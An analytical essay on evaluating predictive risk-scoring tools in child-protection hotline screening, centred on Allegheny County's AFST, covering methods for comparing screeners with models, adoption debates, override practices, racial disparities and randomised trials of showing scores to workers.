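Since $r$ could be anything from 0 to 100, the model could be anywhere from 3 points behind to 17 points ahead. Suppose that similar-looking referrals that the workers investigated led to removal 25% of the time. If $r$ is also 25, the model is 2 points ahead. That lead disappears if the closed referrals were 10 points less risky than they looked on paper. Rambachan and colleagues call such a threshold the "breakdown" level. People who know the hotline can then discuss whether hearing the call could plausibly make a 10-point difference, which is a much easier question than whether the workers or the model are better.

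Rambachan and colleagues apply the method to personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In an analysis that ignored confounding, a credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They report how much confounding it would take for this difference to vanish, so readers can judge whether that much is likely.

### Recent comparisons of people, models and both together

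A method published in 2025 by Ben-Michael and co-authors gives an exact answer to one version of the question. It requires a trial that randomly assigns cases to people working alone or to people working with a model. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains the method.

Suppose one group of workers decides alone and another decides with the model, and each group screens in 500 of its 1,000 referrals. Courts remove 100 of the children the first group screened in and 130 of those the second group screened in. Because the assignment was random, the total number of children whom courts would remove after an investigation, $N$, should be about the same in both groups. The first group missed $N-100$ of these children and the second missed $N-130$, which is about 30 fewer whatever $N$ is. This comparison doesn't require knowing what would have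 happened to any screened-out child. The second group also made 30 fewer unnecessary screen-ins, so it made about 60 more correct decisions in all.

The method assumes that the outcome depends on the decision and not on how somebody reached it. Allegheny's rule that investigators never see the score would help this assumption hold. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, a 2026 paper on experimental design, deals with the further complication that a worker's decision today may depend on algorithmic advice from earlier cases.

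A model deciding alone is harder to evaluate, because no trial carries out its decisions. Ben-Michael and co-authors can give only a range for its performance. When both kinds of error count equally and there is a single group of workers, the range is twice as wide as the share of cases that the workers closed and the model would have investigated. In the example above that share was 10%, so the model's lead could lie anywhere in a 20-point range. Combining outcomes from both groups in a trial narrows the range but does not eliminate it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise gives only ranges when decision-makers have information that is not in the records. It gives exact results under the assumption that outcomes are missing at random among cases with the same records.

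*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared workers alone, workers with an algorithm, and an estimate for the algorithm alone. The estimate used assumptions chosen to favour the algorithm, so it was bound to beat the workers alone, and that result is not evidence that the algorithm is better. Children came to slightly less harm when workers had the algorithm than in this best case for the algorithm alone, at least under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps. The difference could be due to chance, but the result still counts against replacing the workers. The outcome measured was harm to children, which is closer to the screeners' goal than removal is.

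### Missing outcomes and wrong targets

Most of these methods would estimate a badly chosen target just as well as a good one. In a list of which biases published methods address, Guerdan and colleagues credit Coston and colleagues' method with handling intervention effects and Lakkaraju and co-authors' method with handling selection bias, but neither with correcting a gap between the recorded outcome and the goal. Bounds do not correct that gap either. In the trial example, the 60-referral difference is exact, but it is a difference in predicting what courts would do after an investigation.

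Of the exceptions on their list, only the expert-consistency method of De-Arteaga and co-authors also handles missing outcomes. It uses workers' decisions as labels where workers reliably agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), an earlier paper on the idea, presents it as a way to fill in missing outcomes. If every screener closes a certain kind of call, nobody learns what an investigation would have found, so the method assumes that the screeners were right. It relies on this assumption for both problems, so an error shared by all the screeners would undermine both solutions.

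*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that when researchers choose a quantity because they can estimate it exactly, the estimates "commonly lack substantive relevance". It favors ranges for quantities that would help somebody decide what to do. For a hotline, a wide range for the harm an investigation would prevent may be more useful than a precise AUC for predicting removal.

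Hospital records can help with both problems. A hospital can record an injury whether or not the county investigated the family, so this outcome is also available for screened-out children, and it is a closer measure of danger than a court order is. But the records still show only one of each child's two potential outcomes, and injuries are a poor measure of neglect. To compare its screeners with a model, a county could use injuries as the outcome, put bounds on the unobserved outcomes of decisions that nobody carried out, and report how much confounding would reverse the ranking.

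## How the comparisons were used to adopt the tools and supervise workers

Allegheny County began using the AFST in August 2016, before most methods for comparing workers fairly with a model had appeared. The county still defended the tool partly by arguing that it was more accurate than current practice.

### The accuracy claim

The county asked a philosopher and a professor of child and family studies to review the ethics of its plan. In *Ethical Analysis*, Dare and Gambrill (2017) wrote that predictive models are "more accurate than any alternative", including very good professionals relying on judgment and experience. They cite no study for this. Research on clinical and statistical prediction would have supported the claim for people making forecasts, but the screeners were not making forecasts.

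Dare and Gambrill also found "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". In the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), officials called this their most important point of agreement with the reviewers and linked it to the tool's "demonstrated accuracy above current decisions". According to a later department web page, the reviewers approved the tool "particularly because its accuracy exceeded the alternatives".

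The county described the two reviewers as independent, but both belonged to the consortium that won the contract to build the tool, according to Allegheny County DHS's methodology report for Version 1. Their endorsement was therefore not an outside check on the accuracy claim, though that doesn't make their reasoning wrong.

The demonstration the officials had in mind is hard to find. The Version 1 report has no table that scores the screeners and the model side by side. The closest table groups past referrals as the model would have and gives the share of each group that screeners had sent for investigation.

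| Model's group | Share of referrals | Investigated | Removed within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 24% | 1.8% |
| Medium | 28% | 36% | 4.4% |
| High | 27% | 49% | 8.9% |
| Mandatory screen-in | 24% | 75% | 22.3% |
| All | 100% | 47% | 9.7% |

Screeners had never seen a score, yet they investigated the highest-scoring group three times as often as the lowest-scoring one. They closed a quarter of the cases in the highest-scoring group, but fewer than one in four children in that group later entered foster care, so most of those closures were probably correct even when judged by whether the child was later removed from home.

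In its 2024 summary, Allegheny County DHS claimed that screeners had investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. The table matches the second figure but gives 24% for the first. The summary does not give a source for either figure or define the groups. The county may have re-sorted the old referrals with a later version of the model, or used a different cutoff for "lowest risk". If so, that change alone roughly doubled the share of low-risk families whom screeners seemed to have investigated needlessly.

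The summary attributes both figures to unread records and inconsistency between screeners, which may well explain some of the disagreement. But a screener who read every record and judged present danger perfectly would also disagree with a ranking by removal risk.

### Comparisons with a checklist

The county's documents also compare predictive models with Structured Decision Making (SDM), a set of checklists that caseworkers fill in by hand. About two-thirds of US states use a version of the SDM risk tool.

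The Version 1 report compares the AFST's removal model with a published test of SDM in California. The developers divided Allegheny's children into groups of about the same relative size as SDM's. In the top 7%, 36% of the Allegheny children entered foster care, compared with 13% of the California children. The top group's rate was 23 times the lowest group's for the model and 9 times for SDM.

The comparison covered different children in different states. The follow-up lasted two years in Allegheny and 18 months in California, and removal was almost twice as common overall in the Allegheny sample. The developers chose the ratio of top to bottom because it should be less sensitive to the length of follow-up, and they called the exercise a "small case study". A bigger difficulty is that the comparison scored SDM on removal, although that version of the checklist was designed to predict repeated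 maltreatment. The screeners were also scored on an outcome they were not trying to predict.

A later California project is fairer on the first point. In 2016 the Children's Data Network at the University of Southern California received a two-year grant to build a model like Allegheny's, using only child protection records. Its researchers, some of whom had developed the AFST, compared the model with California's own SDM risk assessments. That comparison produced the figures of 74.9% and 50.3% for foster care placement among the 7% of children whom each method ranked highest.

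For SDM's top 7%, the placement rate was 13% in one California study and 50.3% in the other. The two studies must have counted different children or followed them for different lengths of time, so neither figure alone shows much about the danger a "very high" rating indicates. The large gap between model and checklist, almost 25 points, is more informative.

That gap, however, is between a model and a checklist. Allegheny County used no assessment tool before the AFST. Its screeners had access to the records, talked to the caller and used their own judgment. The California result is a reason to prefer a model to that checklist, but it does not show whether the model beats the judgment of Allegheny's screeners, even at predicting removal.

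### From accuracy to deployment

Nobody in these documents sets out the whole argument from accuracy to deployment. Put together from its parts, it runs:

1. The model predicts the target better than the screeners' decisions do.
2. The target is a good enough stand-in for the goal.
3. The county's records allow a fair test.
4. Better predictions lead to better decisions.
5. So the county should use the model.

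The first premise is probably true of removal and re-referral, although the staff scored slightly higher on plain accuracy in the corrected data from the tool's early use. Dare and Gambrill assert both this premise and the fourth. They reason that a more accurate instrument will produce fewer false positives, which stigmatize families, and fewer false negatives, which leave children unprotected. This follows only if "false" means wrong about danger, but the developers had measured errors about removal and re-referral.

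Dare and Gambrill come closest to defending the second premise when they discuss race. They concede that a family's history with the agency may lead the model to overstate its risk, but answer that a home visit will reveal the truth. That works for families the model ranks too high. If the county closes a call because the model ranks a child too low, there is no visit to correct the mistake.

The developers were more careful. In the Version 1 report, they wrote that the idea of latent risk at a hotline "is poorly developed", which casts doubt on the second premise. They also warned that past screening decisions shape the outcomes in the data, which casts doubt on the third. Officials had both warnings in the same package of documents as the praise for the tool's accuracy.

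On the fourth premise, Dare and Gambrill asked what good it does to diagnose more asthma if no effective treatment follows. They made their approval conditional on training, monitoring, enough money, and effective services. The county replied that its immediate concern was to find the right children for an investigation, and that the investigation was itself the intervention. This version of the premise is more modest but still unproved, because the families most likely to lose a child are not always the ones an investigation would help most.

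Dare and Gambrill also found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument. The developers had made such an argument when they recommended leaving race out of Version 1, even though including it predicted removal slightly better. They reasoned that the versions with and without race caught the same share of maltreatment deaths and near-deaths, and that including race would have put more Black children in the top group. This sensible decision gave up a little accuracy on the target for something the county cared about more.

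The choice of method points the same way, though less clearly. In early 2017 the developers tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees. If each method flagged the riskiest quarter, the random forest would catch 77% of the children later removed and the regression already in use would catch 58%. They kept the regression for the time being, and later chose LASSO for Version 2 after weighing accuracy against how easily the county could check and maintain the model. (The random forest's lead may have been partly an illusion, given the mistakes that researchers later found in how the team had tested Version 1.)

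The county committed itself to a predictive tool before it had any accuracy results to compare. It asked for proposals in 2014, awarded the contract that autumn and chose the hotline in mid-2015. It said it wanted the tool for practical reasons, because files went unread and decisions were inconsistent. A father's criminal record, for example, might decide one referral and go unnoticed in another.

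The comparison became important next, when officials had to defend going ahead. As Kawakami and her co-authors say, managers used it to justify deployment. The documents don't show that it was the main cause, and a county might have made the same choice because of the unread files alone.

Those practical reasons need their own evidence. A model always gives the same score to the same records, which removes one kind of inconsistency, but screeners may still treat similar families differently depending on how they use the score. Consistency is also worth having only if the decisions are reasonably good, since a hotline could be perfectly consistent by ignoring everything callers say.

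### Existing practice as the alternative

Dare and Gambrill's best argument is that the county has to compare the tool with what would happen without it. Screeners decide on calls every day with or without a model, and they too make mistakes, look for evidence that confirms a first impression, and treat Black and white families differently. Rejecting a model because it sometimes errs would hold it to a standard that no hotline has met.

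This is right, and critics of the AFST sometimes forget it. Before the tool, screeners had closed calls about 10 of the 21 children who later died or nearly died of maltreatment. An argument for leaving the hotline alone has to accept that record too. (The removal model would have given a score of 15 or more in half of the 18 such calls that the developers could score. There are too few cases to rank anyone.)

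But a comparison with existing practice needs a measure that is fair to both sides, and the measure is exactly what is in dispute.

There were also alternatives to a risk score besides existing practice. Kawakami and colleagues report that workers said they would rather have had software that helped them make sense of the evidence in front of them. Such software would have dealt with the unread files without requiring anyone to predict a court order.

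Staff could also find out more about the family. Under the old rules, they could not close a discretionary referral involving a child under seven without a *field screen*, a visit to check on the child before deciding whether to investigate. The developers found that screeners were more inclined to screen out Black children where a visit was compulsory, and more inclined to screen in Black children than white ones where it was not. Dare and Gambrill thought that field screens seemed to correct for bias. Other differences between younger and older children could also explain the pattern, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

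When the county launched the AFST, it lowered the age for compulsory visits to three and under. It also added triggers, such as a fourth referral in two years with no investigation, and let staff request a visit for a child of any age. The overall effect on the number of visits is unclear. The documents don't compare using the score with making more visits, a comparison that would have been as relevant as the one with California's checklist.

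### Defaults, overrides and feedback

County officials wrote in 2017 that the score should never override a worker's clinical judgment. Screeners were told in their three-hour training that the tool did not dictate any response. But for about a quarter of referrals, Version 1 displayed "mandatory screen-in", and screeners had to accept the referral unless a supervisor overrode the requirement. The county documented and reviewed every override.

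Although the county trained the model on removal and re-referral, it set this threshold, which triggers its most forceful rule, to catch as many children as possible who had died or nearly died of maltreatment. The mandatory group included 49% of them. In all but 18 of these cases, the injury or death had come before the referral, at about the same time or within 50 days of it. The developers said they were using these children to identify high-risk families and were not claiming that an investigation would have saved them.

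With Version 2, the county replaced "mandatory" with a default, which Vaithianathan and colleagues call a "nudge". A supervisor must give a written reason to close a high-risk referral, but not to follow the default. The county later added a default to close low-risk referrals. An agency that fears missing a child more than wasting a visit has good reason to make risky cases laborious to close. But the rule also creates more work for supervisors who act on information the model lacks, such as signs that the caller has a grudge against the family.

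In the tool's early period, supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins. That rate alone does not show whether they were using good independent judgment or stubbornly resisting the tool. Staff had closed about the same share of such referrals before they had any score, although the two counts cover different periods and may not be comparable. And since about 78% of the children in this group were not removed within two years, a supervisor who picked overrides at random would usually have been right by the removal standard.

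Workers were afraid to disagree with the tool. Kawakami and colleagues write that management expected screeners not to do so "too often", and that screeners thought their jobs might be at risk if they did. Some limited their disagreements, saving them for the families who needed them most. The evidence for this fear comes mainly from interviews with the thirteen staff described earlier. The county's documents confirm that it reviewed overrides, but they mention no penalties. The county maintains that screeners always have discretion. Both accounts can be true, since screeners can have formal discretion and still be afraid to use it.

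Screeners could submit feedback on scores they thought were wrong. One said that this mostly led to someone "just explaining to you why the score is actually right". That must sometimes have been the correct reply, because staff did not know which data the model used and some had mistaken ideas about it. But a screener might also have noticed something the model missed, or might have thought that removal was the wrong target to predict. Explaining how the model reached the score of 18 does not answer that last objection.

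In its 2024 summary, the county acknowledges that some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool and thought managers discounted their views, but says their reluctance should be considered alongside the large literature on error and bias in human judgment. The county plans to give screeners personal feedback on overrides that "may either improve or weaken performance". If it measures performance by removals, the feedback will teach screeners to forecast removals, and the comparison between workers and model will eventually become fair because the workers' job has changed. The county also plans to study effects on child safety, and may show several scores for different outcomes. Either would give screeners better feedback than a removal two years later.

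Once managers review cases where screeners disagree with the score, agreement is no longer evidence that the score is right. Screeners who follow a score of 19 because they believe it is right leave the same record as those who follow it to avoid writing a justification.

### Six ways workplace AI fails

Kawakami and colleagues fit this history into a wider pattern, which they call an *AI failure loop*. People who overrate AI and underrate workers build tools that do not suit the work, and the tools then make the workers' skill still harder to see. They list six failures that reinforce one another:

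- *Expertise misunderstanding*: leaders and developers misjudge what the workers do, as when they take a screener's task to be long-range prediction.
- *Managerial over worker needs*: the tool serves the organization's targets first. Allegheny's request for proposals asked for efficiency and consistency.
- *Design exclusion*: workers have little say. The developers gathered screeners' views only after building the model, through surveys that mostly checked whether they had understood the training.
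- *Inappropriate evaluation*: the test favours the AI, as a test on removals does.
- *Forced use*: workers cannot refuse the tool.
- *Unwarranted blame*: workers take the blame when it disappoints. The clearest example comes from schools, where developers and districts blame teachers if tutoring software goes unused.

They argue that the loop is most dangerous in occupations that society undervalues, and they draw their cases from social work, home health care and school teaching. They contrast these workers with higher-status ones. Doctors ignored decades of expensive decision aids, so developers began asking doctors what they needed. Judges can disregard a risk score without fearing for their jobs, while call screeners have to run the AFST on every discretionary referral.

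The authors chose the three occupations because they had already worked with people in them, and they looked for common themes. This is a reasonable way to develop an idea, but it cannot show how often the failures occur or whether low status causes them. At least one of the six failures also occurs outside undervalued work. In the 1950s, psychologists were already arguing about studies that scored clinicians, including psychiatrists, on outcomes those clinicians had never studied.

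The charge that workers were excluded is only partly true in Allegheny. The developers asked frontline staff whether to score every child on a referral or only the named victims, and followed their advice. Screeners' reactions to high re-referral scores later helped end the use of re-referral as one of the tool's two targets. But staff had no part in deciding whether a prediction was what they needed.

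### Whether to measure workers against AI

Kawakami and colleagues go further and question whether anyone needs to measure human performance against AI. They suggest that some work cannot or should not be turned into numbers, and that an agency could judge a tool by other standards, such as worker satisfaction. They also want workers to control what data managers collect about them and who sees it. They worry that measurements made to evaluate a tool will end up being used to monitor staff, and Allegheny's review of overrides shows that this is realistic.

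The strongest objection concerns the families, because a hotline can be a happy workplace and still send investigators to the wrong homes. Without measurement, nobody would know that Allegheny's screeners investigated Black children more often than white children, or that they had closed many calls about children who later died or nearly died. If workers could withhold unfavourable results, they would have a power over families that no public agency should give its staff. Critics of AI need measurement as much as its vendors do, because claiming that a tool failed to improve decisions also requires a comparison.

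A county can measure a service without ranking its employees against software. It could compare what happens to children when screeners have the tool with what happens when they don't, and keep the results out of individual appraisals. Kawakami and colleagues argue persuasively that scores are misused, but their case for giving up measurement is much less persuasive.

Checking a tool before adopting it might prevent some of these problems. In 2024, Kawakami, Coston and three co-authors published the *Situate AI Guidebook*, a toolkit they designed with public agencies to help the groups involved discuss an AI proposal early. In Allegheny, a useful time for this discussion would have been mid-2015, after the county had chosen the hotline but before the developers had settled on a target. Screeners could have said then that they were not trying to predict foster care. Such a discussion takes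 few resources, but an agency can write down the objections and proceed as planned, so it protects workers and families only if those objections can stop the project.

### Adoption and withdrawal

Several agencies have abandoned tools of this kind. Oregon announced in 2022 that it would drop its screening tool, and Kawakami and colleagues say research on the AFST partly influenced the decision. They also report that Denmark cancelled development of a child welfare risk model, partly because of public scrutiny. Illinois and Los Angeles have dropped tools too, though Allegheny's 2024 summary lists Los Angeles County among current users of such decision aids, along with three Colorado counties. Allegheny has kept the AFST through years of criticism, including scrutiny by the US Justice Department that the Associated Press reported in 2023.

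The federal government is now encouraging adoption of predictive models. On 5 March 2026 the Administration for Children and Families, the agency responsible for federal child welfare programmes, published an issue brief called *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*. (The agency's later grant announcement misdates it to March 2025.) The brief describes predictive models as more accurate and more consistent than manual tools, and much less work. This again compares the models with a checklist, which is the relevant comparison for the many states that use SDM, at least if they want to predict the same thing. The brief does not compare the models with workers' own judgment.

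The Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), a notice inviting applications, describes professional judgment as critical but "prone to error when used on its own", especially where caseloads are heavy and staff turnover is high. Hotline intake is among the uses the agency most wants to see. Grantees must monitor their models, including recalibration, risk thresholds and "opportunities for clinical overrides". The monitoring items don't include checking whether the predicted outcome matches what the workers are deciding, although grantees could add that check themselves.

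The think tank FREOPP argues for these tools by asking whether frontline workers should keep making life-and-death decisions without all the available information. This argument is better than the one from accuracy because it doesn't depend on scoring workers against a target. But it supports giving workers the information itself, and a score from 1 to 20 contains very little of it.

StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reports that Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation will each receive about $600,000 for three-year projects due to start on 30 September 2026. Some will use models to sort hotline calls, while others will work on foster placements or paperwork. Alex Adams, the official in charge, stressed that the projects are for "decision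 support, not decision making". Allegheny County says much the same of the AFST, but its screeners still felt pressure to agree with the tool.

*ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (Administration for Children and Families, 2026) reports that officials hope the tools will keep low-risk families out of foster care and speed up placement for children who need it. But if a grantee trains its model on removals and the project succeeds, courts will remove different children, and the model will be predicting the agency's old practice. The grantee would then have to retrain it on removal decisions that the model had influenced.

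Only a handful of agencies use predictive models so far, but Adams pointed out that states don't have to wait for another round of grants. The federal government already pays half of certain costs for any state that wants to build a model.

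## What happened when workers were given the scores

Agencies that adopt a screening model generally put its score on the workers' screens and leave the decision to them. How much this helps children is a different quantity from the model's lead in accuracy. Write $Z=1$ if the workers handling a referral can see a score and $Z=0$ if they cannot, and let $H$ be the harm the child goes on to suffer. If chance decides who sees a score, the effect of providing it is

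$$E[H \mid Z=1] - E[H \mid Z=0],$$

the average harm with scores minus the average harm without them.

Suppose a county can investigate 300 of 1,000 referrals. After seeing the scores, its workers visit 20 families they would otherwise have left alone and drop 20 they would have visited. If visits prevent an injury in three of the added families and would have prevented one in the dropped families, the scores have prevented a net two injuries. This benefit depends on how the scores change workers' decisions, so a mediocre model may help if it prompts someone to read a file they hadn't read, while even an excellent model prevents nothing if workers ignore it.

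Retrospective comparisons cannot show what would have happened under decisions that nobody carried out. A randomised trial of scores avoids this problem because workers make real decisions in both groups, and random assignment makes the two groups of families similar at the start. Researchers can then count injuries in each group without judging any single decision or assuming that workers were forecasting removals. They still need to choose a meaningful outcome, and removals are hard to interpret even in a trial because better-chosen investigations could raise or lower them.

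Most studies of workers with scores have measured something other than harm. Several ask only whether workers agreed with the score.

### Whether workers followed the scores

After the AFST went into use, Allegheny County discovered that a technical fault had been giving the model wrong inputs. Database queries were returning zeros, so a family with several earlier referrals could appear to have none. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether screeners follow a wrong score. They worked out the score each referral should have had and compared it with the decision, using data up to December 2017.

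Among referrals shown with a score from 11 to 15, screeners investigated about 30% when the correct score was no higher than the one shown and almost 60% when it was higher. Some referrals should have carried the "mandatory screen-in" flag but appeared with a placement score more than 12 points too low. Screeners investigated these as often as referrals that carried the flag.

De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as evidence that people can catch a model's errors. The screeners could still open the correct records, and had learned to work from them before the county had a tool. But screeners who never looked at the score would produce the same pattern, since they would decide from the records and the call. Decisions from before and after August 2016 provide evidence that screeners gave the score some attention. The county investigated about 45% of referrals in both periods, but among referrals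 whose correct score called for the mandatory flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

In a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the fault had not struck at random. Even among referrals with the same correct score, screeners investigated more of those that the screen showed too low, and the county afterwards offered more of these families services or reopened their cases. These families were probably worse off in ways that even the correct score did not capture. The paper also has a hint that screeners trusted the mandatory flag too much when it appeared by mistake, but this happened in only 41 referrals. (Its overall investigation rates, 63% before the tool and 57% after, are well above those in other studies of this hotline, so the changes it reports are more reliable than the levels.)

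Both papers mainly treat the correct score as the right answer, so they measure agreement with a model the screeners could not see. They also look at how often investigations led the county to accept a family for services, an outcome closer to the family's needs. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that this share rose from 18% to 21% once screeners had the tool. Investigators did not see the score, so their judgment is a fairly independent check, although other things may have changed at the agency in the same months.

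Another software accident made a study possible in a large county in the western United States, where the case management system could display a risk score to teams that met in the morning but not to teams that met in the afternoon. The county introduced the tool in December 2021. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, analysed about 130,000 records of children in referrals from October 2020 to September 2023. They report that access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some families to a less intrusive assessment. They found no such effect for higher-risk families, and the effects faded after the early months.

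These results deserve little weight. The method compares the change in morning decisions with the change in afternoon decisions, but the researchers had no reliable record of which session handled each referral before the tool arrived. After the tool was in use, morning teams investigated 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, a difference much larger than the reported effects. The findings on low-risk families are also inconsistent, with a rise in investigations described in one passage and a fall in the abstract.

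Haim and Vaithianathan also measure how well the staff's decisions predicted removal within two years. They conclude that "real decisions fail to predict a removal outcome" and that a policy based on the score would have done better. But they point out that the score omits the current allegation, so it does not fully match the legal standard the teams have to apply. This is a good reason not to treat the staff's poor result on removals as a sign of poor work.

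Douglas County, Colorado, ran a randomized trial in which only some teams could see the scores. According to Eiermann and colleagues' summary, workers with scores became slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals and were no less likely to close low-risk ones. The trial cannot show whether the scores made children safer. *Better Together?* reports that it had too little statistical power to detect effects on later outcomes, partly because of the pandemic. The county also assigned scores by team and day, so a family that was referred several times was likely to get a team with a score eventually.

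The transcripts of Douglas County's meetings help explain why the scores changed so few decisions. Teams discussed each referral before opening the score. If the score matched their view, they moved on without questioning it. If it was near the middle of the scale, they saw no use in it, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". If it surprised them, they usually found a reason to think the model was wrong. Eiermann and colleagues examined 207 referrals, only some of which came with a score, and found two where a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse, but took the child's unexplained cuts more seriously after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a team had meant to close an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a 20, they alerted the colleagues handling the open referral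 and proposed combining the two.

Both changes look sensible, but a measure of agreement would score them no higher than two cases of blindly following the tool. The recordings come from the tool's early days, when some caseworkers admitted they had not read the training materials, so practice may have changed since.

### Mistakes about removal

Other studies examine whether Allegheny's screeners made better decisions once they had scores. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's evaluation used an interrupted time series, which tracks an outcome over many months to check for a break when the policy changes. According to the summary in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), the AFST seems to have made decisions to investigate more accurate, especially for white children. The follow-up lasted 17 months, too short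 to detect modest effects reliably. The evaluation measured accuracy by whether an investigation led to further action, which is closer to the family's needs than a court order would be.

Rittenhouse and colleagues had far more data, 79,725 GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. Two of the colleagues, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the AFST under contract to the county and disclose a continuing financial interest in such work. The paper counts a false negative when the county closed a referral and a child on it entered foster care within six months. It defines false positives in two ways, and the table gives each kind of mistake as a share of all GPS referrals.

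| Decision and what followed | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, then a removal | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigated, no removal | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, nothing substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Every rate fell. As a check, Rittenhouse and colleagues looked at CPS referrals, which the county must investigate whatever the score. False positives rose among these referrals, so a general trend in reporting or removals is unlikely to explain the improvement.

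The first two rows still measure the model's own target over a shorter period. The AFST makes the county more likely to investigate children with a high chance of removal, and once the county investigates a child, that child can no longer count as a false negative, whatever the outcome. A fall in the first row therefore shows that the tool did what its developers built it to do. Rittenhouse and colleagues also say that the tool caught severe maltreatment that screeners had missed. This claim assumes that courts remove only maltreated children, as the researchers acknowledge in a note. They think errors in removal decisions would not distort the comparison much, because the tool is unlikely to have changed how often courts make such errors.

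Substantiation, in the last row, is not the AFST's target but sounds like a closer measure of harm. The same two developers had rejected it as a target because it has no very meaningful definition for GPS referrals. A large fall in such an ambiguous measure is encouraging, but it does not establish that fewer children were hurt.

### Whether the AFST or the workers narrowed the racial gap

Rittenhouse and colleagues report that before the AFST, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving only white children. After the AFST was introduced, the gap was 3.3 points narrower. Their estimates imply that it narrowed mostly because the county investigated Black families less often. The raw investigation rate fell by about 4 points for Black families and by less than 1 point for white families. Among referrals with scores of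 18 to 20, most of which carry a default to investigate, the gap narrowed by 6 points. The scores and the default rule may both have contributed, and the study cannot fully separate their effects.

Fogliato and colleagues found no change in the gap. Both they and Stapleton and colleagues also estimated what the gap would have been if the model had decided alone. The table shows the gap in percentage points, though the three papers group children somewhat differently.

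| | Workers before the AFST | Workers with the AFST | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues, corrected data | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | – |

Keeping the columns separate resolves part of the dispute, because the AFST could have narrowed the workers' gap even if the workers kept it narrower than the model alone would have. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the last column is purely theoretical, since the county never intended the tool to decide alone. The column is still useful to anyone who wants to limit workers' discretion, because it suggests that doing so could widen the gap.

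The two studies do disagree about the first two columns, and imprecision is a better explanation than their different dates. Fogliato and colleagues' regression has a margin of error too wide to rule out a change of three points. The dates do not explain the disagreement because, by Rittenhouse and colleagues' yearly estimates, the gap fell sharply in 2016 and then partly recovered. Fogliato and colleagues' data, which end in December 2017, should therefore include the effect near its strongest.

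Before-and-after designs also assume that nothing else changed the gap at the same time. Rittenhouse and colleagues know of no other change in the county's screening process connected with the launch. But the county changed its rules on compulsory home visits when it introduced the AFST, which could have widened or narrowed the gap. The tool seems more likely to have narrowed the gap slightly, mainly among high-scoring referrals, than to have left it unchanged. The estimate that it removed about a third of the gap is much less certain.

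Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that the racial gap in removals within three months of a referral narrowed by 1.7 points, or about half, when they used CPS referrals as a comparison group. That estimate is significant only at the 10% level. They argue that the earlier gaps were partly unwarranted, because screeners had investigated Black children more often than white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They measured that potential by foster care placement, so if courts are quicker to remove Black children, the researchers will have counted some of the unfairness as a real difference in danger.

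### Fewer injuries in a Colorado trial

*Better Together?* is the only study here that measured harm to children outside the child protection system and had a reasonable chance of detecting a change. The trial covered 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. It randomly assigned each family to have its referrals shown with or without a score, and the family kept that assignment if it was reported again. Teams of about five workers chose which families to investigate. The score predicted removal within two years, almost entirely from records the workers could look up themselves. Teams did not have to use the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

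The researchers linked the children to statewide hospital records and combined six kinds of visit into an index of harm. Workers' access to the score reduced the index by 0.05 standard deviations, a measure of how widely children's results vary. Children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one shown if the score had no effect.

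| Hospital visits | Average per child without scores | Change with scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |

All six estimates are in the same direction, but none is individually significant at the 5% level. The combined index is significant, with a p-value of 0.046, but the researchers had specified only its six components in advance, not how to combine them. A simple count of distinct visits of these kinds gives a p-value of 0.10. The most striking result, which they had not planned to test, is that 60% fewer children fell into the worst 1% for harm. That is about 20 children, so a few families could have made a large difference.

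The trial found no detectable effect on removals or new referrals. Only about 2% of the children entered foster care, so even a 15% change in removals would probably have gone undetected. The trial would have shown almost no effect if judged by the model's target.

Nor did the teams follow the score. They investigated about 30% of children with or without it, and high-scoring children were hardly more likely to get an investigation than low-scoring ones in either group. (An earlier draft reported that workers with the tool had turned away from high-scoring children. That result went away when the researchers left out 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings, where nobody consulted the score.)

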